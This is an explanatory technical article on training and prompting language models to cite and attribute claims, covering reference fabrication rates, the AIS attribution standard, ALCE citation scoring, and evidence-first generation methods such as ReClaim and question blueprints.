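# Training and prompting language models to cite and attribute their claims

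## What it means for a model to cite its sources

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can answer factual questions fluently, but its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Citation is one way to deal with this problem. The model, or other software working with it, links each statement to a document, passage or quotation that readers can check. By 2023, search products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were already answering questions with references to web pages. Researchers have since tried many ways to make the references trustworthy, including plain instructions in the prompt, specially built training data, and software that looks for sources after the answer is written.

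Citations make a model's claims easier to check. With a good citation, the reader can compare a sentence with a text already at hand instead of having to find sources and decide which of them matter. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model writing from passages in its prompt may also make fewer factual errors. Both benefits depend on the citations pointing to real sources.

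### References from memory

A language model with no search engine and no documents in its prompt will still produce a reference list if a user asks for one. The list is unreliable because training favours likely continuations and therefore, as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, fluency and plausibility over accuracy. Later training on human feedback can make this worse if it penalises "I don't know" and rewards a confident reply. References also follow a very regular format, so a model can combine a surname from the right field, a title with the right vocabulary and a real journal into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

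*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) recounts that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand in 2023 and found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Newer models still invent papers. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. They then searched four bibliographic indexes for every title. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses named a paper that they could not find. For the five models first released in 2026, the pooled figure was 35.3%. The test is harsh because 50 of the 69 missing references were themselves fabrications that had appeared in published papers, so most passages had no genuine original to recall. A model could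 still have offered a real paper on the subject or declined.

A model can name a real paper and still get its details wrong. When a response gave a real title and a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists typically had a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers at almost the same rate (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%.

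A model's references are somewhat easier to verify when it reasons more before answering. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references relevant to each of 1,000 papers, once at a low reasoning setting and once at a high one. They could match 78.3% of the references to a bibliographic record at the low setting and 84.8% at the high one. Unmatched references are not necessarily invented, since a real paper can fail to match. The type of work requested also matters. All ten of the mostly smaller models in Naser's audit invented more references when the prompt requested recent work than when it requested foundational work, perhaps because training text mentions older, famous papers much more often. *GhostCite* (2026) also reports a wide spread between models,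 with invalid citation rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

Some of these references end up in the scientific record. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 alone. Web search gives a model real documents to cite, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with search still invent citations. Even a real, correctly described paper may not support the sentence that cites it, and Topaz and colleagues did not test for this.

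### Claim, evidence and support

A *claim* is a statement in the model's answer that a reader can check, usually one sentence. *Evidence* is the document, passage, sentence or quotation that a citation points to. Evidence *supports* a claim when it is enough on its own to establish the claim.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this idea into a formal standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Under AIS, a system supplies a claim *s* along with a set *P* of source parts, such as paragraphs or table cells. The claim is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as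 November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because the hearer can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

Sentences in real answers usually depend on context. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The full definition therefore requires that a sentence be interpretable given the preceding conversation and the time of speaking. The sentence must also have a declarative paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and makes sense without the conversation. The "according to" test applies to that paraphrase. A question to the user doesn't meet the definition, because even a paraphrase that makes sense by itself is still a question.

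The study's human raters followed the same order, with five judging each output. They first saw the output without the source and said whether they could understand everything in it. Then they saw the source and said whether it supported all of the information. Hiding the source at first turned out to be important for keeping raters strict, because people tend to forgive a vague sentence when the source lets them fill in what is missing. An output failed if any part of it was unsupported or any detail was even slightly altered.

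People can still disagree in borderline cases about whether a source supports a claim, because no text can be read entirely without background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical edition.

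AIS does not assess the quality of the source or the truth of the claim. If the paragraph on Harrison had the wrong year of birth, an answer that gave the resulting wrong age would still be attributable. Support also does not show that the model used the evidence to produce the claim, a further property called *faithful citation*.

### Where the evidence comes in, and how much of it

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and sorted their methods by where the evidence comes from. In *parametric* methods, the model cites from memory, using what it learned in training and stored in its parameters (its numerical weights). In *non-parametric* methods, the system receives outside text while it is running. They counted 25 parametric and 126 non-parametric approaches, as some papers had more than one. The percentages below are shares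 of the 126 non-parametric approaches.

| When evidence enters | What happens | Name in the survey | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | The system retrieves documents and the model writes with them in its prompt | Post-retrieval | 58% |
| Before writing | The user supplies the evidence along with the request | In-context | 20% |
| During writing | The model decides as it goes whether to fetch more evidence | In-generation | 4% |
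| After writing | The system looks for sources for the claims in a finished answer | Post-generation | 18% |
| From memory | The model names sources with no outside text | Parametric | 25 approaches, outside the percentages |

Work on citing from memory is thinner than the count suggests, since 72% of those papers only evaluate how existing models behave.

A system can retrieve evidence and write citations at different times. In *generation-time citation*, the model writes the text and its citations in one pass. In *post-hoc attribution*, the system adds citations after the text is written. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two directly. A system can also combine these stages by retrieving passages, having the model write from them, and then matching the passages to sentences.

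How much checking the reader still has to do depends on the size of the cited evidence. A reader given a link to a long report has to find the relevant line in it. A single quoted sentence takes a few seconds to compare but may leave out context that would change its meaning. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, who ran their search in February 2025, 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, 12% cite sentences and 2% cite exact token-level spans. Use of the finer sizes was growing faster.

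### How the ALCE benchmark scores citations

Comparing methods takes a common task and a common score. Of the 19 evaluation frameworks in the survey, only two had found use in more than one study, and one of these is ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A system receives a question and a large collection of text in passages of 100 words, a length they chose partly because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page. It has to retrieve relevant passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each statement. ALCE treats every sentence as a statement, or every item where the answer is a list. The questions come from three datasets, 1,000 from each:

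- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with several right answers. The United States broke away from England in 1776 or in 1783, depending on whether one means the declaration or the treaty. The collection is 21 million passages of Wikipedia.
- QAMPARI, on the same Wikipedia passages, has questions whose answer is a list, such as the films in which Gong Li appears.
- ELI5 has "why" and "how" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with 899 million passages from the web.

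ALCE scores an answer for fluency, correctness and citation quality. On ASQA, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. On QAMPARI, it is the precision and recall of the response's list of answers, with full recall for any five correct items. On ELI5, a language model draws three short claims from a human-written answer, and correctness is the share of those claims that the response implies.

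The citation scores rest on an *entailment model*, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Write φ(*premise*, *hypothesis*) = 1 if the model finds that the premise implies the hypothesis, and 0 if it does not. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C* joined together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.
- A citation *c* in *C* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.
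- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0.

*Citation recall* is the average recall over all statements in the answer, and *citation precision* is the average precision over all citations. A cited passage is irrelevant if it cannot establish the claim by itself and the other cited passages establish the claim without it. Two passages that each establish the claim both count as good, because human writers often cite more than one source for an important point.

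Suppose an answer has four sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | What the entailment model finds | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Passage 1 is enough by itself; passage 2 is irrelevant | 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 3 and 4 | Neither is enough alone, but together they establish B | 1 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1 | Passage 1 does not establish C | 0 | 0 |
| D | none | Nothing to judge | 0 | none |

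Citation recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2/4, and citation precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 3/5. Sentence D lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a system that cites rarely but well can have high precision and poor recall.

The automatic judge can err because it outputs only yes or no. If a passage supports part of a claim but the other passages are sufficient without it, the judge marks it irrelevant, although a human reader might accept it. The judge also gets some claim-passage pairs wrong. Gao and colleagues compared it with human ratings and found it accurate 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

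High citation scores are also easy to get by copying. On ASQA, returning the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing it scored 99.4% on both citation measures, but its fluency score was 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT. Copying only the first two sentences of the passage fixed the fluency problem and kept both citation scores at 98.7%, but the result contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

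### Three meanings of "coverage"

Papers often call that last quantity coverage, but they also use the word for two other measures. *Answer coverage*, which the two copied sentences lack, is how much of the content expected in a good answer is present. *Attempt rate* is the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines. *Gold-citation coverage* is the share of a dataset's reference citations that appear in the output.

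Accounting for attempt rate can change which model looks best. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and its rate when it did answer was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 13.0% and almost never declined. Gold-citation coverage has a different weakness. Several documents may support the same claim equally well, so a system that supports every claim can still score poorly because it found different documents from the dataset's compilers. Saxena and colleagues report a trade-off between coverage and citation correctness. More correct citations would then come with thinner answers if coverage means answer coverage, more refusals if it means attempt rate, and fewer of the expected sources if it means gold-citation coverage.

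## Prompting a model to cite as it writes

The most direct way to get citations is to put source passages in the prompt and instruct the model to cite them. This requires no training, and it works to some degree on any model that follows instructions. Schreieder and colleagues found that 78% of the studies they surveyed used prompting, although the field still has no standard template.

### The parts of a citing prompt

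The prompt below is invented and has the same parts as ALCE's, but its passages are much shorter and it has one worked demonstration instead of two.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question from the passages below and from nothing else. Some of them may be irrelevant. End every factual sentence with the label of a passage that supports it, like (P2). Give one to three labels per sentence, and no more than the sentence needs. |
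| Demonstration: passages | P1 (Titan): Titan is the largest moon of Saturn. P2 (Christiaan Huygens): Huygens discovered Titan in 1655. |
| Demonstration: question | What is Saturn's largest moon, and who found it? |
| Demonstration: answer | Saturn's largest moon is Titan (P1). Christiaan Huygens discovered it in 1655 (P2). |
| Passages | P1 (Brooklyn Bridge): Work on the bridge began in January 1870, and it opened on 24 May 1883. P2 (Roebling family): John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, died in 1869. His son Washington took over as chief engineer. P3 (Emily Roebling): Washington Roebling fell ill in 1872, and his wife Emily carried his instructions to the engineers at the bridge. P4 (Manhattan Bridge): The bridge opened in 1909. |
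| Question | Who was in charge of building the Brooklyn Bridge, and how long did it take? |

Gao and colleagues varied some of these parts separately, testing ChatGPT on the ambiguous questions in ASQA. Their full instruction resembles the one above but adds a request for a journalistic tone. When they shortened it to a one-sentence request for a good answer with proper citations, citation recall fell from 73.6% to 69.6%, while precision hardly changed (from 72.5% to 73.2%). The longer instruction therefore seems to help mainly with claims that would otherwise have no citation or too little evidence.

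The passage labels deal with invented references, because the model only writes a label, which software converts into a title and a link. ALCE's labels are numbers in square brackets. Software can reject a number that matches no passage, but this check misses a valid number attached to the wrong sentence.

Demonstrations show the model where to put citation markers. ChatGPT's citation recall was 69.3% with no demonstrations, 74.6% with one and 73.6% with two, so the second brought no measurable gain. Demonstrations can't make up for a model that follows instructions poorly. On ASQA, Meta's LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction training, had a citation recall of 10.6%, while Vicuna-13B, a version of it with such training, reached 51.1%. The LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages, but they cited the wrong passage or none.

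ALCE allows at most three citations per sentence because more rarely helped. Its minimum of one is harder to justify, since it encourages the model to cite something even when no passage supports the sentence. Under the prompt in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the model should instead answer from its own knowledge and omit the citation if the document is irrelevant. Readers can then see which statements have no source, although ALCE would score each one as a failure.

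Models tend to meet a citation quota. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote academic-style text on 144 claims with no documents to draw on. Each prompt asked for five or eight citations. In total, the prompts asked for 17,856 citations and the models supplied 17,443.

### Where the output goes wrong

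A good answer to the bridge question would be:

> Washington Roebling took over as chief engineer of the Brooklyn Bridge after his father John died in 1869 (P2). He fell ill in 1872, and his wife Emily carried his instructions to the engineers (P3). Work began in 1870, and the bridge opened in 1883 (P1).

Three common faults leave the wording of this answer untouched and change only its markers. ALCE would score them as follows, assuming that its entailment model makes no mistakes:

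| Markers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| None on the second sentence | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| All three bunched after the last sentence | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P4 in place of P1 on the last sentence | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The bunched version scores worst, even though it includes all the evidence and a patient reader could match it to the sentences. The wrong label lowers the score less but is more misleading, because a reader who follows it finds a different bridge and a different year.

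Missing citations are the easiest fault to catch. *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a few lines of code to split an answer into sentences and search each one for a bracketed number. With the paper's prompt, between 0.52% and 4.47% of sentences on ASQA had no citation. Finding a wrong citation is much harder because a person or another model has to compare the sentence with the cited passage.

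Gao and colleagues printed a sample output with this harder kind of fault. The question was why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella while a sweet called Cookie Dough Bites is safe. The first three sentences of the answer stay close to the passages. In the last, the model states that the sweet contains pasteurised egg and heat-treated flour, and cites two passages. One reports an official warning about raw flour, and the other is by a parent who bakes with pasteurised eggs. Neither mentions the sweet or heat-treated flour. According to the dataset's reference answer, the sweet is safe because it contains no egg. None of the five passages in the prompt included this explanation, and the model supplied a plausible one of its own.

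### Full passages, summaries or searches

ChatGPT could read about 4,000 tokens at a time in 2023, enough for five passages and the rest of the prompt. The top five passages contained only 56.8% of the expected answers on ASQA. Gao and colleagues therefore tried several ways of getting more material in front of the model. These are ChatGPT's scores on ASQA, in per cent:

| What the model sees | Answer coverage | Citation recall | Citation precision |
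|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Summaries of ten passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Snippets from ten passages | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Summaries, with full text on request | 39.1 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| Passages the model searches for as it writes | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |

Full passages gave the best citations but improved the content of the answers less. With no passages, ChatGPT still reached an answer coverage of 38.3%, though citations added afterwards supported few of its claims.

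For the *summaries*, ChatGPT was given the question and condensed each passage to at most 50 words, dropping passages it judged irrelevant. For the *snippets*, it extracted a useful span instead. Both methods shortened the passages about sixfold. Answer coverage rose but citation quality fell, which Gao and colleagues attribute to detail lost in the compression. Compression probably does explain most of the fall, although the number of passages also doubled. When a ChatGPT version with a longer context window went from five full passages to ten, its citation recall fell only from 76.2% to 75.3%, and its citation precision from 76.5% to 75.0%. Coverage may have risen partly because answers written from summaries were longer, averaging 50 words compared with 40, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an expected phrase.

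On QAMPARI, by contrast, where the answer is a list of names, summaries raised citation recall from 20.5% to 23.6% and precision from 20.9% to 25.7%. The summarising prompt includes an instruction to keep names, dates and numbers, so a summary may omit little of the information needed for a list.

In the version with full text on request, the model starts from summaries and can request up to three passages at a time by printing "Check" and their numbers. Software inserts their full text, the model writes a sentence, and the software removes the text to save space. ChatGPT tended to issue one check after another without writing anything, so Gao and colleagues forced it to write after each one. Checking brought citation recall back to the level of full passages, but the gain in answer coverage disappeared and citation precision recovered only partly. The researchers suspect that models of the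 time were poor at this kind of interactive work.

Searching while writing did worst on ASQA. The model begins with only the question and writes a search query. Software then shows it the best match among the 100 passages already retrieved, and removes that passage after the model has written a sentence. Gao and colleagues concluded from the outputs that it is hard to write a detailed query before seeing any passage. Seeing one passage at a time must also make it harder to write a sentence that draws on two. Citation quality was lower than with full passages on all three datasets, but answer coverage on ELI5 was slightly higher (13.4% against 12.0%).

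All of these figures describe models from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the variants on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. There is much less need for summaries now, because current models can read far more text at once. Even in 2023, GPT-4 with 20 full passages reached an answer coverage of 44.4%, citation recall of 73.0% and citation precision of 76.5%, covering more and citing better than ChatGPT did with summaries. Full text probably still leads to better citations, because summaries leave information out. The poor result for searching came from a model that was not trained to search and had an awkward set of commands, so it is much weaker evidence about today's systems, which developers train to search. The more recent *How Do LLMs Cite?* reports that prompt wording still affects both how often the answer is correct and how readily the model cites.

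### Reasoning steps in the prompt

A citing prompt usually describes the finished answer and leaves the model to work out how to get there. Ji and colleagues added a procedure, in the style of *chain-of-thought* prompting, where a model gets to an answer through intermediate steps. Their one demonstration works through these steps:

1. Decide which passages are relevant to the question.
2. For each relevant passage, write a statement that answers part of the question, and cite that passage.
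3. Where two statements imply each other, keep one and give it the citations of both.
4. Put the statements in order and join them into an answer.

In the second step, the model cites the evidence for each claim as it writes the claim, so it doesn't have to trace facts back to their sources afterwards. It adds a second citation to a sentence only if another passage led to the same statement.

The method was tested on six open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. The clearest evidence is a comparison on ASQA between two one-demonstration prompts, one with the steps and one without. For LLaMA-2-70B, the steps raised citation recall from 63.7% to 69.1%, precision from 58.1% to 67.9% and answer coverage from 38.8% to 42.6%, while fluency fell from 85.2 to 82.1. A separate repair stage, which has the model add citations to any sentence without one, added another 1.1 points of recall and 1.9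 of precision. Without the steps, the repair stage made almost no difference to this model. For LLaMA-33B, which had no instruction training, the steps raised recall only from 19.9% to 23.3%.

Some of this gain may depend on the particular wording of the prompt. Ji and colleagues wrote five descriptions of the same procedure, and LLaMA-2-70B's scores varied considerably across them on every measure. The steps also take up space in the prompt, and four of the six models could read only 2,048 tokens, which left room for one demonstration and three full passages per question.

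Newer models can reason at length without being shown how, which may make a hand-written procedure less useful. Mobini and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the references GPT-5.5 gave from memory, but this doesn't show how much reasoning helps when the passages are already in the prompt.

Citing can also help a model reason. *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that require combining facts from several places in a long text. Under *chain-of-citation* prompting, the model names a passage for each step of its reasoning. Under *chain-of-quote* prompting, it also copies out the relevant words. Both prompts require the model to locate information before drawing a conclusion from it, which should make irrelevant passages less distracting. Li and colleagues tested the prompts on three datasets with commercial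 and open models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that both generally improved on ordinary chain-of-thought. Better reasoning does not guarantee, however, that each cited passage supports its step. *CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) also builds a chain-of-thought method around attribution, at several levels of detail.

### "According to" prompts

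A prompt can also name a source without supplying any of its text. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to ordinary questions. They wanted to know whether a model would then repeat more of the Wikipedia text it had seen in training. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of all 25-character strings in an answer that occur word for word in the source collection:

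QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the collection) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Actual Wikipedia pages score 99.9% against the Wikipedia collection, while documents from a broad collection of training text score about 17%, because common phrases appear in many kinds of text. To test whether the score was related to accuracy, Weller and colleagues checked 50 answers in each of four score bands. Made-up information appeared in 20% of answers in the lowest band and 6% (three answers) in the highest.

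The phrase that worked best on ChatGPT was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised overlap with Wikipedia (the QUIP-Score) from 32.8% to 37.0% and the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 33.9%. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.6%. Naming Reddit instead of Wikipedia lowered the overlap on Natural Questions to 26.5%, which shows that the source named had an effect beyond that of a longer prompt. A phrase worded as if a direct quotation from Wikipedia were about to follow barely increased the overlap (to 33.8%) and cut accuracy to 27.6%.

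The method also worked with other sources. On questions about US tax law, a prompt naming the tax code raised the overlap from 4.4% to 13.3%, and accuracy rose from 52% to 55%. Larger models improved with the added phrase, while small ones gained nothing or did worse. GPT-4's overlap on ELI5 rose by 17.6% in relative terms. Weller and colleagues took this trend to suggest that the method would work better as models grew, but they tested no model newer than GPT-4.

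Even where the method works, it makes the answer as a whole overlap more with Wikipedia but doesn't link any claim to an article or passage that a reader could check. The overlapping text can also be irrelevant. When asked to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan about what "only you can" do (prevent forest fires), one model answered "remember" and supported this with an explanation of human memory. That explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than the one the model gave without the added phrase. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses training instead of prompting. It samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by QUIP-Score, and trains the model to prefer those that quote more.

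## Choosing the evidence before writing the answer

Under an ordinary citing prompt, a model writes a sentence and then picks a citation for it. The sentence may already mix details from several passages with others from the model's memory, so there may be no citation that fits. In several methods, the system instead chooses the evidence for a sentence first, and the model then writes the sentence from that evidence.

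### From spans to sentences

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits text generation into three steps. The input is a set of documents, plus a question if the task is question answering.

1. *Select.* The model copies out short spans that help to answer the question. Software looks for each span in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
2. *Group and order.* The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each future sentence, and puts the groups in order.
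3. *Write.* The model writes one sentence per group. It sees the documents with that group's spans marked, along with the sentences it has already written.

The output is a text in which every sentence has the spans of its group as its evidence. The researchers' prompts include a worked demonstration about the carpet at the Oscars:

| Step | Result (question and answer paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Question | What colour was the carpet this year, and why wasn't it red? |
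| Select from document 1 | A: "reimagine the carpet color"; B: "so the talent could better transition from daytime arrivals to the evening" |
| Select from document 2 | C: "The celebrated carpet at the Oscars"; D: "will be a 'champagne' color this year" |
| Select from an interview | E: the event "begins so early in the day with the sunshine and the heat"; F: "everybody's dressed up for a night event" |
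| Group and order | A, B, C and D; then E and F |
| Write sentence 1 | The carpet was champagne this year, to better transition "from daytime to evening arrivals". |
| Write sentence 2 | This was necessary because the Oscars start early, in the heat, but everybody is dressed for a night event. |

Grouping lets the first sentence combine the colour from one document with the reason from another. But both sentences go slightly beyond their evidence. Span B describes guests who arrive by day and stay into the evening, not guests who arrive in the evening. Spans E and F describe a problem but don't state that the change is necessary. A strict rater could reject either sentence, even though the evidence was chosen first.

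The method needs no training. Slobodkin and colleagues ran it on Google's Gemini-Pro with a few demonstrations per step. They also tried merging the last two steps into one chain-of-thought prompt. On 45 test questions, an entailment model classified 49.8% of sentences as supported when Gemini wrote and cited in one pass with ALCE's prompt, 78.7% with the three steps and 89.3% with the merged version. The difference was much smaller when human raters judged support, with 87.6% for ALCE's prompt and 94.4% for the merged version. The automatic evaluation probably exaggerates the gap because Gemini cited whole documents with ALCE's prompt, an average of 2,153 tokens for each sentence it wrote, and an entailment model may handle that much text badly.

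The researchers measured the length of the evidence instead of citation precision, and it fell to 48 tokens per sentence in the merged version. Raters then needed 35 seconds to check an answer instead of 59. The answers were closer in wording to the reference answers, but raters found them slightly less helpful (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.7).

Summaries of news articles came out worse. Raters found 79.9% of sentences supported with the merged version, compared with 89.3% with ALCE's prompt. About 42% of the 109 sentences they rejected were partly supported, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or a neighbouring one. For example, one sentence names Obama, but its evidence mentions only "the president". This probably happens because the text around the spans stays in the prompt while the model writes.

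The extra steps also make answering slower. The full procedure took a total of 17.8 seconds per answer and the merged one took 9.6, compared with 6.7 for ALCE's prompt. Training a small model of 447 million parameters for each step worked less well than prompting Gemini. Only 52.7% of the sentences the small models produced on the question-answering task were supported.

### Quotes before the answer or between its sentences

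FRONT, a system from 2024, takes a question and retrieved passages, extracts a list of grounding quotes, and then writes an answer with citations. The model must be trained to produce the quotes and then the answer. Preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two outputs, keeps the answer consistent with the quotes.

*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReClaim, a method that instead alternates between evidence and answer. It also starts from a question and passages, but outputs a sequence r₁, c₁, r₂, c₂ and so on. Each reference r consists of sentences from the passages, and each claim c is the part of the answer based on the reference before it. The claims are joined to form the answer.

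A model can follow this pattern from a prompt alone, but the best version uses two trained models. The *reference model* sees the question, all the passages and everything written so far, and picks the next reference. Software restricts it to complete sentences from the passages. The *claim model* then writes the next claim, seeing only the new reference and the earlier references and claims.

Xia and colleagues compared FRONT and ReClaim with a model that had learned from automated rewards to write and cite in one pass. All three systems used Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives citation recall, citation precision and answer coverage, in per cent:

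| System | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 75.5 / 69.4 / 47.7 | 59.1 / 51.6 / 19.1 | 67.8 / 60.1 / 15.3 |
| FRONT | 72.2 / 66.0 / 56.5 | 64.0 / 59.1 / 18.1 | 73.6 / 68.9 / 14.7 |
| ReClaim, two models | 89.5 / 78.7 / 55.0 | 86.3 / 58.6 / 17.6 | 86.3 / 60.2 / 12.7 |

FRONT cited better than the one-pass model on ELI5 and on ExpertQA, a set of expert-curated questions. It cited slightly worse on ASQA, but its answers there contained much more of the expected content. ReClaim had by far the highest recall on all three datasets. Its precision was less impressive, partly because precision falls with every unnecessary sentence in a reference, though one extra sentence adds little reading. ReClaim's citations were about 22% as long as those from ALCE's prompt.

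ASQA and ELI5 came with "gold" passages, which make the task easier than ordinary retrieval does, so these scores aren't comparable with most others on the two datasets. ReClaim's recall was still high on ExpertQA, which used ordinary retrieval. The three systems were also trained on different data, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the order of writing.

### Questions as a plan

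A model can also plan its answer as a list of questions. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reads a query and ten passages, then writes such a list, called a *blueprint*. It then writes the answer, with one sentence for each question and passage labels in the text. For the Brooklyn Bridge query, the questions might be who the chief engineer was, and then when work began and ended.

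In the *abstractive* version, the model writes the questions itself. In the *extractive* version, another model first generates five questions for each passage, and the main model copies the ones it needs. Each question in the plan can then be traced to a passage, but the system has to generate questions for every passage it retrieves.

Both versions need training. Fierro and colleagues used LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 6,599 training examples to which an entailment classifier had added citations. They also trained the same model to cite without a plan, which gives a clean comparison:

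| Version | Cited sentences supported (automatic) | Sentences fully supported (human) | Overlap with reference answer (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 72.6% | 46.9% | 63.7 |
| Abstractive blueprint | 74.2% | 49.4% | 63.5 |
| Extractive blueprint | 74.4% | 58.3% | 73.0 |

The first column is similar to citation recall but excludes sentences without citations, and the study didn't measure citation precision on this dataset. Planning alone made little difference. The larger gains came with questions tied to particular passages, although the extractive model also had extra information because its input included those questions.

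The abstractive model also cited well on ALCE without further training. Human raters found 88.1% of its sentences on ASQA and ELI5 fully supported, compared with 76.5% for ChatGPT. But its average correctness across ALCE's three datasets was 17.3%, lower than ChatGPT's 24.4%. The test didn't include a version of the model without a blueprint, so the good citations may come more from training on cited answers than from the blueprint.

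### Whether the order makes the difference

The usual argument for choosing evidence first is that a language model conditions each token on the text before it. A claim written after its evidence therefore depends on that evidence, while a claim written before it can't. But the model also conditions on everything else in the prompt. Let *x* be the question and documents, *e* the evidence and *s* the sentence. The two orders correspond to two ways of factoring the same probability:

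p(*e*, *s* | *x*) = p(*s* | *x*) · p(*e* | *s*, *x*) = p(*e* | *x*) · p(*s* | *e*, *x*)

So in principle, a model could behave identically in either order. Choosing the evidence first may still be easier to learn, and it lets the designer go further and remove the documents from the writing step, leaving p(*s* | *e*). The model then has no other passage to draw on, though it can still use its memory.

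The experiments by Xia and colleagues help to separate these effects. The scores below are for ASQA, in per cent except for fluency, and all the versions use Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters:

| Version | What the writer of the claim sees | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer coverage | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, prompted | All passages | 54.7 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
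| Reference first, prompted | All passages | 77.7 | 62.1 | 50.7 | 90.1 |
| Reference first, one trained model | All passages | 68.2 | 58.9 | 53.3 | 89.8 |
| Reference first, two trained models | Earlier output and the new reference | 92.1 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 88.1 |
| Trained reference model, untrained claim writer | The new reference only | 94.5 | 80.8 | 33.0 | 29.2 |

Prompting the model to reverse the order raised recall by 23 points without training. Some of that gain may be spurious, because the entailment model compared each claim with the reference as the language model had written it, and only 75.5% of the reference text in the prompted version matched the passages. A claim could therefore be counted as supported by a misquotation when the real sentence didn't support it. ChatGPT gained less from the same change. Its recall rose on ELI5 and ExpertQA but fell from 74.5% to 72.5% on ASQA,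 and its precision fell on all three.

Removing the passages had a clearer effect. Recall was 68.2% with one trained model that could see everything and 92.1% with a separate claim model that couldn't see the passages. The separate model also had its own training, but an untrained writer that saw only the new reference had even higher recall. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from limiting what the writer can see.

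The blueprint experiments fit this explanation. Fierro and colleagues moved the citations from the answer into the abstractive plan, so the model cited its passages before writing the answer. The share of supported sentences fell from 74.2% to 61.5%. All the passages were still in the prompt, so the model could still draw on ones it had not cited.

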